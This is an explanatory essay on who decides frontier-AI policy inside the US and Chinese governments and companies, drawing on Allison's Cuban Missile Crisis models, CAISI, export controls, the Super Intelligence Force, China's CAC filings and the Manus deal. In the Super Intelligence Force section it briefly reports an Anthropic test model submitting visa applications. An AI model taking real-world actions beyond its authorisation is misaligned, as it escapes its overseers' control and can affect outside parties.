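# Who makes decisions on frontier AI inside governments and companies, and how that shapes races

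## What is decided about frontier AI, and what does it mean to say that a country decides?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few private companies do most of that work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in China. Governments buy the models, test some of them, control the trade in the chips that run them, and occasionally restrict who may use them. News reports and strategy papers tend to describe all this in sentences with a country as the subject, such as "the United States is ahead", "China is catching up" or "America has chosen speed". This shorthand is convenient, but it leaves out the people who made the decision. Many of them do not work for a government, and some of their colleagues may have opposed the decision.

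### The decisions

Eight kinds of decision matter most for how fast and how carefully frontier AI advances. A company starts a large training run, the long computation on many thousands of chips that produces a new model. It may then use the model for its own coding and research, often before any public release, which is called internal deployment. It can release the model to the public as a service, which it can later change or withdraw. It can also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. Chip makers sell the processors needed for all of this, and governments permit or forbid the sales. Armed forces buy models for military work. Companies and governments can pause training or release. They can also make commitments, which range from a company's safety framework (a published policy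 that ties safeguards, or a halt, to what its models can do) to an agreement between states.

The table lists the kinds of actor that could make each decision and the kinds that could stop or delay it. It includes actors that may never use their power, such as a board that could dismiss a chief executive over a release.

| Decision | Who could make it | Who could block or delay it |
|---|---|---|
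| Starting a large training run | Company executives | The board; investors and cloud partners who supply money and computing power; a government that withholds chips |
| Internal deployment | Company executives and research managers | The board; safety staff, where company rules give them a say; a government with legal power over use inside the firm |
| Public release | Company executives | The board; a regulator whose clearance the law requires; an export-control agency |
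| Publishing weights | Company executives, sometimes the founder alone | The board; investors who want to sell access; a government with suitable export or security law |
| Selling or restricting chips | Chip makers, within limits that governments set | The exporting government; the importing government, if it tells its firms not to buy; a legislature |
| Military purchase | Defence ministries and armed forces | The legislature that votes the money; a company that refuses the terms |
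| Pausing | Executives, for their own company; a government, for firms under its law | Directors and investors who fear losing ground; agencies or legislators who oppose a halt |
| Signing a promise | A chief executive; a head of government | The board; a legislature that must approve; agencies that must carry the promise out |

What a government can decide about the public release of a model depends on the country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing on planned talks between Washington and Beijing, describes the offices involved on both sides. In China, companies must register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and public generative AI services. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing body in the Commerce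 Department, examines models under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. Yet in 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control officials, whose office was not set up to block AI models, used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

### Terms

A race here means a contest in which each side speeds up or cuts precautions mainly because it expects a rival to get ahead. For example, a company is racing if it cuts a model's safety testing from two months to two weeks because it expects a competitor's launch, but not if it releases the model early because the tests finished early.

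American politicians often describe the whole country as being in a race. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance", and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect such statements and object to the comparison with a race. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line, because knowledge leaks to whoever is behind. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had the same kind of ability. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades,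 but those leads rest on factories and craft knowledge that are far harder to copy.

Their objection weakens the hope of winning for good, but people can still race and cut corners because they fear a rival. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that talk of a race can produce one, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat. An American company may also hurry because of another American company, but mention China when it asks for lighter regulation.

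The "America" in Schumer's warning is a *unitary actor*, a country or company that an analyst treats as one decision-maker with one set of goals and beliefs. Someone who writes that "China decided to publish its models' weights" treats several companies with different owners and business plans as one decision-maker.

Other terms describe decisions made by many people rather than a single mind. A *principal-agent problem* is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to do what you want. A company's directors have this problem when they must judge a model's safety from a report by the executives who want to release it. A *veto player* is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The CAC is a veto player over the launch of a public chatbot in China, but CAISI is not one in the United States because it can only test and advise.

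A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe its maker will keep even when doing so becomes disadvantageous. A company's pledge to pause if its models become dangerous is credible only if outsiders have reason to think it would stop even while a competitor was taking its customers. Between governments, credibility also depends on which deals people at home would accept (the win-set) and how much political damage a leader would suffer at home for breaking a public promise (the audience cost).

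### Three explanations of one blockade

Scholars of foreign policy argued about the shorthand long before anyone applied it to AI. The best-known treatment is *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), in which Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, explained a single act of the American government three times, each time with a different idea of what a government is.

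In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy's committee of advisers, known as the ExCom, spent most of a week weighing what to do. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Why did Kennedy choose a blockade when most of the committee had at first wanted to bomb the sites?

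Allison's first model treats the nation as a unitary actor. The nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of where each option leads, and it picks the option that best serves its goals. An analyst using the model reasons backwards from the act to the goal that would make it sensible. On this account, the United States had six options, from doing nothing to invasion. Diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to make the missiles operational. A secret approach to Fidel Castro was pointless, since Soviet troops controlled the weapons. An invasion would have set American soldiers against some 20,000 Soviet ones, and an air strike would have killed Russians without any guarantee of destroying every missile. The blockade was firmer than diplomacy and less drastic than an air strike. It left the next move to Khrushchev, and any clash would come in the Caribbean, where the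 American navy had no equal.

The second model treats a government as a loose alliance of large organisations rather than a single mind. Each organisation does what it already has procedures for. Leaders choose from the options these organisations can supply, using information the organisations give them. The best predictor of what the government will do next is what it is doing now.

This model explains why Kennedy gave up on the air strike. He and most of the ExCom wanted a "surgical" attack on the missiles alone. The Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, prepared a much larger attack of up to five hundred sorties against airports and storage depots as well as the missile sites. Its planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and concluded that only extensive bombing would suffice. On 21 October Kennedy asked again for the small strike, and an Air Force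 general told him he could promise no more than 90 per cent effectiveness. Civilian experts studied the question the following week and found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days. On their analysis, a surgical strike had been feasible, and Kennedy had rejected it partly because a planning document labelled the missiles "mobile".

Bureaucratic routines and rivalries also determined when Kennedy had to choose. Officials agreed on 4 October to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the successful flight did not take place until 14 October, because the State Department pressed for less risky methods and the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly. Kennedy speculated that he would probably have chosen less prudently if the photographs had come a week later.

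In the third model, bureaucratic politics, the leaders at the top are also divided. A government's act results from bargaining among officials and agencies with different interests, different information and unequal power, and it may be something none of them intended. Allison's slogan for this is "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that a person's job strongly predicts the position they take on an issue.

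Here the explanation lies in who said what to whom. Kennedy had declared in September that he would act if the Soviets put offensive missiles in Cuba. Congressional elections were weeks away, and the Republicans were campaigning on Cuba, so he could hardly do nothing. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, first argued that the missiles made little strategic difference. When he saw that the president would insist on a strong response, he took up the blockade as a fallback. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, did not want his brother to order a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and close adviser, joined them. The air strike's backers included the military chiefs and the head of the CIA, and Allison thinks Kennedy hesitated more because of who they were than because of what they argued. Allison treats the result as something of a coincidence.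 If any one of several factors had been absent, including the Air Force's mistaken estimate, Kennedy might have ordered the air strike.

Explanations of this third kind are the most interesting and the hardest to check. Allison admits that documents seldom record the bargaining and that each participant knows only a small piece of it. He infers that the Navy never carried out Kennedy's order to move its blockade line closer to Cuba, but he calls this part of his account "somewhat speculative".

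Allison's paper describes the Soviet ships stopping dead on the morning of 24 October as they headed for the blockade, but the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Plan to Destroy Guantanamo* (2008) cites a US Navy officer's note that they had turned around at 3 a.m. Washington time on 23 October, more than a day earlier. The story of a last-minute retreat nonetheless appears in many books, including, according to the Archive, the 1999 edition of Allison's own. Bendor and Hammond concluded in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that all three models need substantial reformulation, and Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 edition does not explain the crisis. The models are best used as three questions to ask about any account of what a government did, and they work for that purpose even where Allison's answers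 about 1962 are wrong.

### The country and the builder

American AI companies can choose whether to submit their models for government testing before release. Under the first model, the explanation would be that the United States weighed the danger and preferred speed. Under the second, it would be that CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which measures and advises but does not license. Under the third, the explanation would depend on the people involved. Asia Society describes several agencies competing to lead on frontier models, and opponents who see even a voluntary review as the start of a licensing regime.

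These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the first is right, testing will become compulsory once the danger looks large enough. If the second is right, compulsory testing will require a new or rebuilt agency, however large the danger looks. If the third is right, the forecast depends on who gains and loses influence.

Everyone who could start or stop the blockade in Allison's case worked for the American government. Kennedy struggled to make the Navy do exactly what he wanted, but he had the authority to command its ships. Frontier AI is different because companies train the models. An American president who wants to stop a training run must persuade, pay or legally compel a company, whose founders, directors, investors and staff may disagree among themselves. This also distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons, the usual comparison, which governments developed. Asia Society calls AI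 the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor incubated, but that is too strong, since no government incubated the car either. Allison's models can also help explain companies' decisions, since he took much of the second model from studies of how firms make them.

So "the country" and "the builder" are different actors. A Chinese official who mistakes an OpenAI release for a White House move may respond to a decision the US government never made, and an American official can make the same mistake about DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot always tell the two actors apart. Asia Society notes that close cooperation between American AI companies and their government feeds a perception in Beijing that the companies are becoming part of the national-security state. That perception will become more accurate as cooperation increases.

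The unitary-actor assumption is still useful for many purposes, as Allison grants, and formal models of races rely on it deliberately. But anyone who wants to forecast or restrain an AI race must also answer three questions that it leaves out. Who decides in each government and company? How does bargaining among those people affect the race, and when does it speed the race up or slow it down? Which promises to hold back are credible, when the person who signs may not control the people who would have to keep them?

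## Who decides in the United States government?

No American official has the job of deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release. Several offices can test a model, others can restrict it or refuse to buy it, and President Trump can overrule most of them. Asia Society divides the government's work on frontier AI into five functions (technical testing, security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and final political approval) and finds that no agency combines them.

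### What each office can do

The table shows the main actors' powers over frontier AI in late 2026.

| Actor | Main function | Can order or block | Can only advise on |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles | Final political approval | Trump can direct agencies, cancel their plans and veto bills | Wiles has no separate legal power and works through Trump |
| Treasury (Scott Bessent) | Diplomacy; financial security | Financial sanctions; the conduct of trade talks with China | Testing and release of models |
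| Commerce (Howard Lutnick) | Industrial policy; export control | Exports of chips; foreigners' use of models | Release to Americans |
| CAISI, inside Commerce | Technical testing | Nothing | The dangers of any model a company lets it test |
| National Cyber Director (Sean Cairncross) | Security review | Nothing at a company; he coordinates agencies' work on cybersecurity | Testing and release of models |
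| National Security Agency (NSA) | Security review | Its own intelligence and cyber operations | Whether a model endangers national security |
| Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Technical testing | Nothing outside their own work | Nuclear and radiological risks |
| Pentagon (Pete Hegseth; Emil Michael, its technology chief) | Military use | Military purchases and their terms | Civilian release |
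| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, or OSTP (Michael Kratsios) | Industrial policy | Nothing | National AI strategy |
| State Department | Diplomacy | The conduct of talks that the president assigns to it | Testing and release of models |
| David Sacks and other outside advisers | Informal influence | Nothing | Anything on which the president will listen |

Officials' legal powers are a poor guide to their influence. Treasury has no responsibility for testing models, but Trump put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations with China that produced the planned AI talks. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, which relies heavily on unnamed sources, described him as the official who dealt with Amazon when it raised safety concerns about Anthropic. Bessent also worried about what Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in computer systems,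 might do to the financial sector. Wiles did not normally handle AI policy, but she took his concern seriously and helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

Commerce has the strongest power any office has used against a frontier model. Lutnick signed the June letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic and led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios judged that the letter effectively created a licensing regime that could eventually affect other companies. OSTP has no comparable power. Kratsios helped draft the AI Action Plan, but an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* described his office as a shop of "thinkers".

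The security agencies want a larger role in testing AI models. Cairncross's office helped draft the executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary, classified review of models' hacking abilities, and has tried to become the lead agency on frontier models. Asia Society considers it a poor fit for that role, because its natural work is network defence and frontier AI raises issues beyond cybersecurity. The NSA has far more influence in Washington than Cairncross's office. It attacks foreign networks and defends American ones, so it has good reason to want to see new models early. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* says the Washington Post reported that intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluations.

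The nuclear laboratories have been doing classified testing for longer. Since April 2024, they and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal, have examined Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to assess whether the models could help nuclear or radiological weapons spread. They also worked with Anthropic on classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear requests. The laboratories know things about weapons that no AI company is allowed to know, but that knowledge is little help in judging other risks, such as whether a model could break into a bank's computer systems.

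### Expertise without authority

Asia Society calls the underlying problem the *expertise-authority gap*, meaning that the people with the skill to evaluate frontier models are not the people with power over them. CAISI is a good test of this idea because it has more expertise in evaluating frontier models than any other part of the government.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluate their advanced models. Regular contact with the companies gives CAISI's staff knowledge that the security agencies lack. But it cannot stop a company from releasing a model that CAISI objects to.

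CAISI could not count on being allowed to publish its work. In May, it announced new testing agreements with frontier developers, but the web page disappeared within days. A source told Axios (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*) that CAISI's staff had been told to remove it, with no explanation. In June, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Asia Society, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies implemented the new executive order. Companies can ignore a private warning much more easily than a published one, so these restrictions reduced what little influence CAISI had.

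CAISI did not control its own leadership either. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Citing the Washington Post, Asia Society attributes the removal to his earlier work as a researcher at Anthropic, which had been quarrelling with the Pentagon and with Sacks. Commerce then chose Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned at the companies that build them. If a quarrel with a company disqualifies its former staff, the government will struggle to hire the experts it needs, even with a larger budget.

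CAISI has no legal power, but its voluntary tests are probably harder to refuse because CAISI and the export-control bureau both answer to Lutnick. If CAISI finds a dangerous ability in a model, he can restrict foreigners' use of it, and every company has known since June that he might. Curi reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that by October the reviews Commerce manages had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

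The NSA has both technical skill and political influence, so it does not fit the idea neatly either. The government has no rule that ties decisions to test results. No official has to act on a bad result, and Commerce can impose export controls without waiting for a CAISI test.

### The camps

In May 2026 Trump called off an executive order on testing AI models, hours before he was due to sign it. Sacks had phoned him to say it was a mistake. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been White House AI czar until March, when he reached the 130-day limit for temporary government employees. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts.

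After the cancellation, unnamed officials described three camps to Politico, whose account The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* relays:

- **Hands-off.** Sacks wanted less regulation, so that American companies could move quickly while China advanced.
- **Security hawks.** Hegseth and Michael feared that rivals, China above all, would get hold of American models and exploit them. The cancelled order did not go far enough for Hegseth.
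- **Light review.** Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to show the government new models before release, but voluntarily.

One official placed Cairncross "caught in the middle", trying to satisfy the industry and protect the government at once.

Some officials did not fit neatly into one of these groups. An official told Politico that Wiles was more hawkish than her middle position suggested. Yet earlier in May she had joined Sacks in playing down a remark by Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, that future AI models might need approval "just like an FDA drug". Hassett then said that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. Wiles apparently wanted the government to see the models without having to approve them. Officials also disagreed about whether testing belonged in Commerce or in the security agencies, so even supporters of testing could easily be on opposite sides.

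By October the groups looked different. Curi still described Bessent and Wiles as encouraging some oversight, but placed Michael with Sacks among those wary of rules that might slow development or reduce competition. Michael may have changed his mind, or he may have held both views all along, since an official can want to keep American models away from China and still oppose rules that slow down American companies. The two accounts rely on unnamed sources and cover slightly different questions, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

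Allison's slogan, that where you stand depends on where you sit, explains some of this. Bessent's job is to worry about banks, and he worried about Mythos because of its possible effects on them. In June, sources told Axios that Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Allison would have expected this kind of quarrel over territory. His slogan explains less about Sacks, who had no department to defend but still stopped an order that several departments had spent months negotiating. Sacks's influence came from access to the president. Even after he stepped back, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was reportedly arguing for similar policies inside the White House.

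The administration denies that it is divided. A White House spokesperson said in May that "the President's team is united in executing his bold agenda". When Axios reported in September that Commerce and OSTP were competing for control of AI policy, the response was "This is fake news." In October, Scott Kupor, a senior official on the president's new AI task force, told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else".

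Unnamed officials often want to damage a rival, so these denials deserve some weight. But part of the disagreement took place in public. Hassett's remark and its retraction were on television. While the administration was still debating an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers, Sacks told G20 ministers that he opposed a new regulator for AI. Kupor said in the same interview that "people have different views and that's totally fine". His denial is most believable if it refers to the goal. Officials seem to agree that America must stay ahead, but they disagree about who should test models and whether the tests should be binding.

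### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump gave the job of reconciling these views to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on 4 October 2026. Its name follows his order that agencies call AI "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Michael; Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press story *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Fortune, 2026).

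The wider membership includes all three camps. Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles are members, and Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. Wiles is also one of the two people who will receive the group's findings.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period for its report, which should be due around 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Sacks, the best-known opponent of regulation, co-chairs that council, so he will help assess the dangers that might justify regulation.

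Industry will remain the main manager of AI risk, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, though the White House had released little detail when the charter first reached the press. The force will review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that the government can make with its existing powers. If the work is unfinished after 120 days, the administration can extend the force or move its functions to an agency. The charter also raises the question of whether companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would be a real change, but so far it is only under study. The force discussed no new laws or rules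 at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and repeated in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The leaders have nonetheless warned companies that they will not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate corrections. Stan describes the force's first case as an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about such events. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said in an interview that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards, while officials remain able to check the results and enforce existing law.

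Only the members' own offices could punish a company. Ferguson's FTC can investigate and sue a company that misleads its customers, and the Pentagon can switch to another supplier. Both threats are serious, but neither gives the force a direct way to stop a training run.

By December, the force had moved on to setting deadlines. On the 3rd, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The summary mentions no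 penalty for missing that target.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, led by Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is its main contact with Clayton's group. It also takes over the work of an earlier task force that challenged state AI laws, so besides punishing the misuse of AI, the department may go to court against states that regulate it.

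The law firm Bracewell analysed the task force's founding memorandum in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Under the memorandum, prosecutors should, on request, notify the task force when they want to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle. Bracewell finds no express requirement for approval, but expects the extra step to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another chance to make their case. The memorandum mainly covers foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud, so it would pose little risk to a company that released a dangerous model without breaking any law.

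### Congress after the midterms

Congress could settle many of these questions by law. It could require testing, give CAISI or a new regulator the power to delay a release, or rule out both. Without such a law, officials have relied on export controls and voluntary agreements, which a later administration could drop. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

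The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. By the next morning they had 228 House seats to the Republicans' 139, with 68 undecided, and led the Senate 54 to 44, with two undecided. The same count appears in Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), which uses figures from the Associated Press and the New York Times, and The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press, Reuters, ABC, CBS and Fox. *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (St. George, 2026) also reports that both chambers changed hands.

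These numbers are too small for Democrats to pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic open to the minority. Even with both undecided seats, Democrats would have 56. A bill that passed would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto, which means 67 votes in a full Senate. Trump told the New York Times, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," which is largely right for new laws.

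But Trump's veto cannot stop a hearing or get a nominee confirmed. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call officials and company executives to testify and subpoena documents. They could ask why CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations and what those evaluations found. The administration may fight such demands in court, but companies usually have weaker legal grounds for refusing. Engadget expects the new majorities to investigate what technology companies have done over the past two years, which gives executives a reason to be careful about how close they appear to Trump.

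The Senate majority can also reject nominees for posts such as commerce secretary or national cyber director. But it has no vote on some of the people who mattered most in 2026, including the White House chief of staff and Sacks, an outside adviser. Congress has broader influence through spending, because it sets CAISI's funding and can attach conditions to the budgets of the agencies in the table. Trump can veto a spending bill too, but he needs one to keep the government open, which gives Democrats leverage.

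The Super Intelligence Force's report is due a few weeks after the new Congress meets. Trump can act alone on any recommendation that relies on existing powers. If the force recommends a legal duty to report incidents, he will probably need votes from Democrats, who may ask for compulsory testing in return.

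## Who decides in China?

Xi Jinping faces no opposition party or election that could delay his AI policy the way the midterms may delay Trump's. But he still has to work through roughly a dozen party bodies and ministries, each with some say over frontier AI. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design". Since the 2022 party congress, Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders and kept any one official from controlling AI policy as a whole.

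### What each body controls

In China the Communist Party directs the state. The party's top body is the Politburo Standing Committee, which has seven members, including Xi. Party commissions bring leaders and officials together on subjects such as cyberspace or science, and steer the ministries.

| Actor | Area of responsibility | Power over frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Party, state and army | Can settle any question he takes up |
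| Cai Qi, Standing Committee | Xi's office; ideology; seats on the commissions for national security and cyberspace | Influences what reaches Xi and how the CAC acts |
| Ding Xuexiang, Standing Committee and executive vice premier | Economic planning, public finance, science | Helps steer state programmes in AI and chips through the Central Science and Technology Commission |
| He Lifeng, vice premier | Finance; trade talks with Washington | Leads trade negotiations; has allies inside the NDRC |
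| Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Industry and state-owned companies | Influences computing infrastructure and state bodies' purchases of foreign chips |
| CAC | Online content, data, public AI services | Can refuse to clear a public service, or act against it after launch |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body | Investment, computing infrastructure | Can forbid or undo foreign takeovers on security grounds |
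| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy | Sets technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research and innovation policy | Decides which research to fund |
| Ministry of Commerce | Trade | Can restrict technology exports, unless a higher body takes over the case |
| Foreign ministry | Diplomacy | Speaks for China in AI talks, but cannot direct the other bodies |
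| Ministries of public security and state security | Network policing; intelligence | Enforce network-security rules and warn leaders of threats |
| People's Liberation Army | Military use | Looks for commercial advances that it can use |

Xi hears about AI from at least two sides. Cai, his chief of staff, oversees the CAC, so its warnings about dangerous models can reach Xi quickly. But the CAC's idea of danger comes largely from controlling information, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Ding hears more about growth and technology.

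The NDRC formally reports to Ding, but He Lifeng's allies still have influence there. Separately, the army's science commission has run rapid-response groups in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an since 2018. These groups look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users.

Asia Society finds that in Beijing, too, no single body can both judge the risks of frontier models and act on its findings.

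### Clearing a chatbot

The CAC's procedure for public AI services grew out of older internet rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI regulation, begins with the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those behind video feeds. Companies had to file these algorithms with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Generative AI services now need clearance if they meet the same test, and almost any public chatbot does.

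A company that wants to launch one goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out which route applies. A company that offers its own model, or runs or fine-tunes someone else's, must make a full filing. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler registration, as AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains.
2. It consults the provincial office of the CAC informally. No rule requires this, but Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, says every company does it.
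3. It carries out a security assessment. The requirements of February 2024, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises, cover the training data, the model and the safeguards. By Tech Jack Solutions' count, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not, so a model that refuses everything fails too.
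4. It files twice, once with the central CAC for the algorithm and once with the provincial CAC for the generative service, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe.
5. Once the filing is complete, the company can launch. It must display the model's name and filing number, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

Either level of the CAC can therefore stop a launch, and a provincial official can discourage one before any paperwork exists. Clearance doesn't protect a product permanently. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules by July 2026. "Dealt with" may mean anything from a warning to removal.

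Still, the CAC allows many services to launch. Digital Policy Alert counted 796 completed filings by the end of February 2026, and AppInChina reports 988 by the end of June, an increase of about 48 a month. Neither total includes companies that gave up after an informal talk, so outsiders can't calculate how often the CAC turns companies down.

The CAC and CAISI mostly look for different risks. The 31 risks concern what a chatbot might write, such as banned political content or discrimination, while CAISI and the American security agencies worry about what a model could help someone do, such as break into a power grid. China's AI Safety Governance Framework does cover hacking, weapons and loss of control, and Asia Society calls its September 2025 second version the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. But the framework is guidance, and a company can complete the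 steps above without showing that its model is safe from these risks. The steps also apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

The NDRC showed another kind of power in the case of Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks for its user. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version. In mid-2025, a few months after releasing Manus, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. On 29 December it announced it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, but press reports put it at $2 billion to $3 billion.

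According to the Financial Times, Xi's National Security Commission soon called Meta's Manus deal a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. The report, relayed in OODA Loop's *Inside China's probe of Meta's 'conspiratorial' $2bn Manus deal*, relies on two unnamed people who learned of the commission's opinion later. The commerce ministry was the first to act publicly, saying on 8 January that it would check the deal against rules on export control, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and mergers.

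In March, the NDRC called two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. This account also comes from three unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says (2)* (2026).

On 27 April, the NDRC announced in a single sentence that the office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to revoke it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The NDRC and the commerce ministry lead these reviews together. Many lawyers had expected the government to use export controls instead, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026). Meta said the deal "complied fully with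 applicable law", according to the Miami Herald.

China gave no reasons in its decision to forbid Meta, an American company, to buy Manus, a Singaporean one, but a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for Chambers reconstructs the legal argument. Chinese law counts an investment as foreign if a foreigner invests in China "directly or indirectly". The decision also referred to the Manus "project" rather than to shares in a particular company, which let officials treat the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter. The parties could not appeal, because the law makes such decisions final.

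The order worked, and Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again (Global Times, *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, 2026). Later that month it was hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market, which it had left. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 review rules.

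Founders of other Chinese AI companies now know that moving to Singapore may not free them to sell. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, tried to reassure them in a commentary titled *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*. But the authorities have not said how much of a company must leave China before the NDRC will no longer intervene in its sale.

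### Bargaining ministries or one man's orders?

Two old theories of Chinese politics would explain the Manus case differently. The American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out the first in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions, including the Three Gorges dam. They found that authority below the top leaders was split among ministries and provinces. Many held equal rank, so they could not give each other orders. Officials who wanted to build a dam had to win over the provinces it would flood and the agencies that would pay for it. This bargaining took years and continued while officials carried out the policy. Scholars call the pattern *fragmented authoritarianism*. It resembles Allison's account of Washington, except that the Chinese public has no vote.

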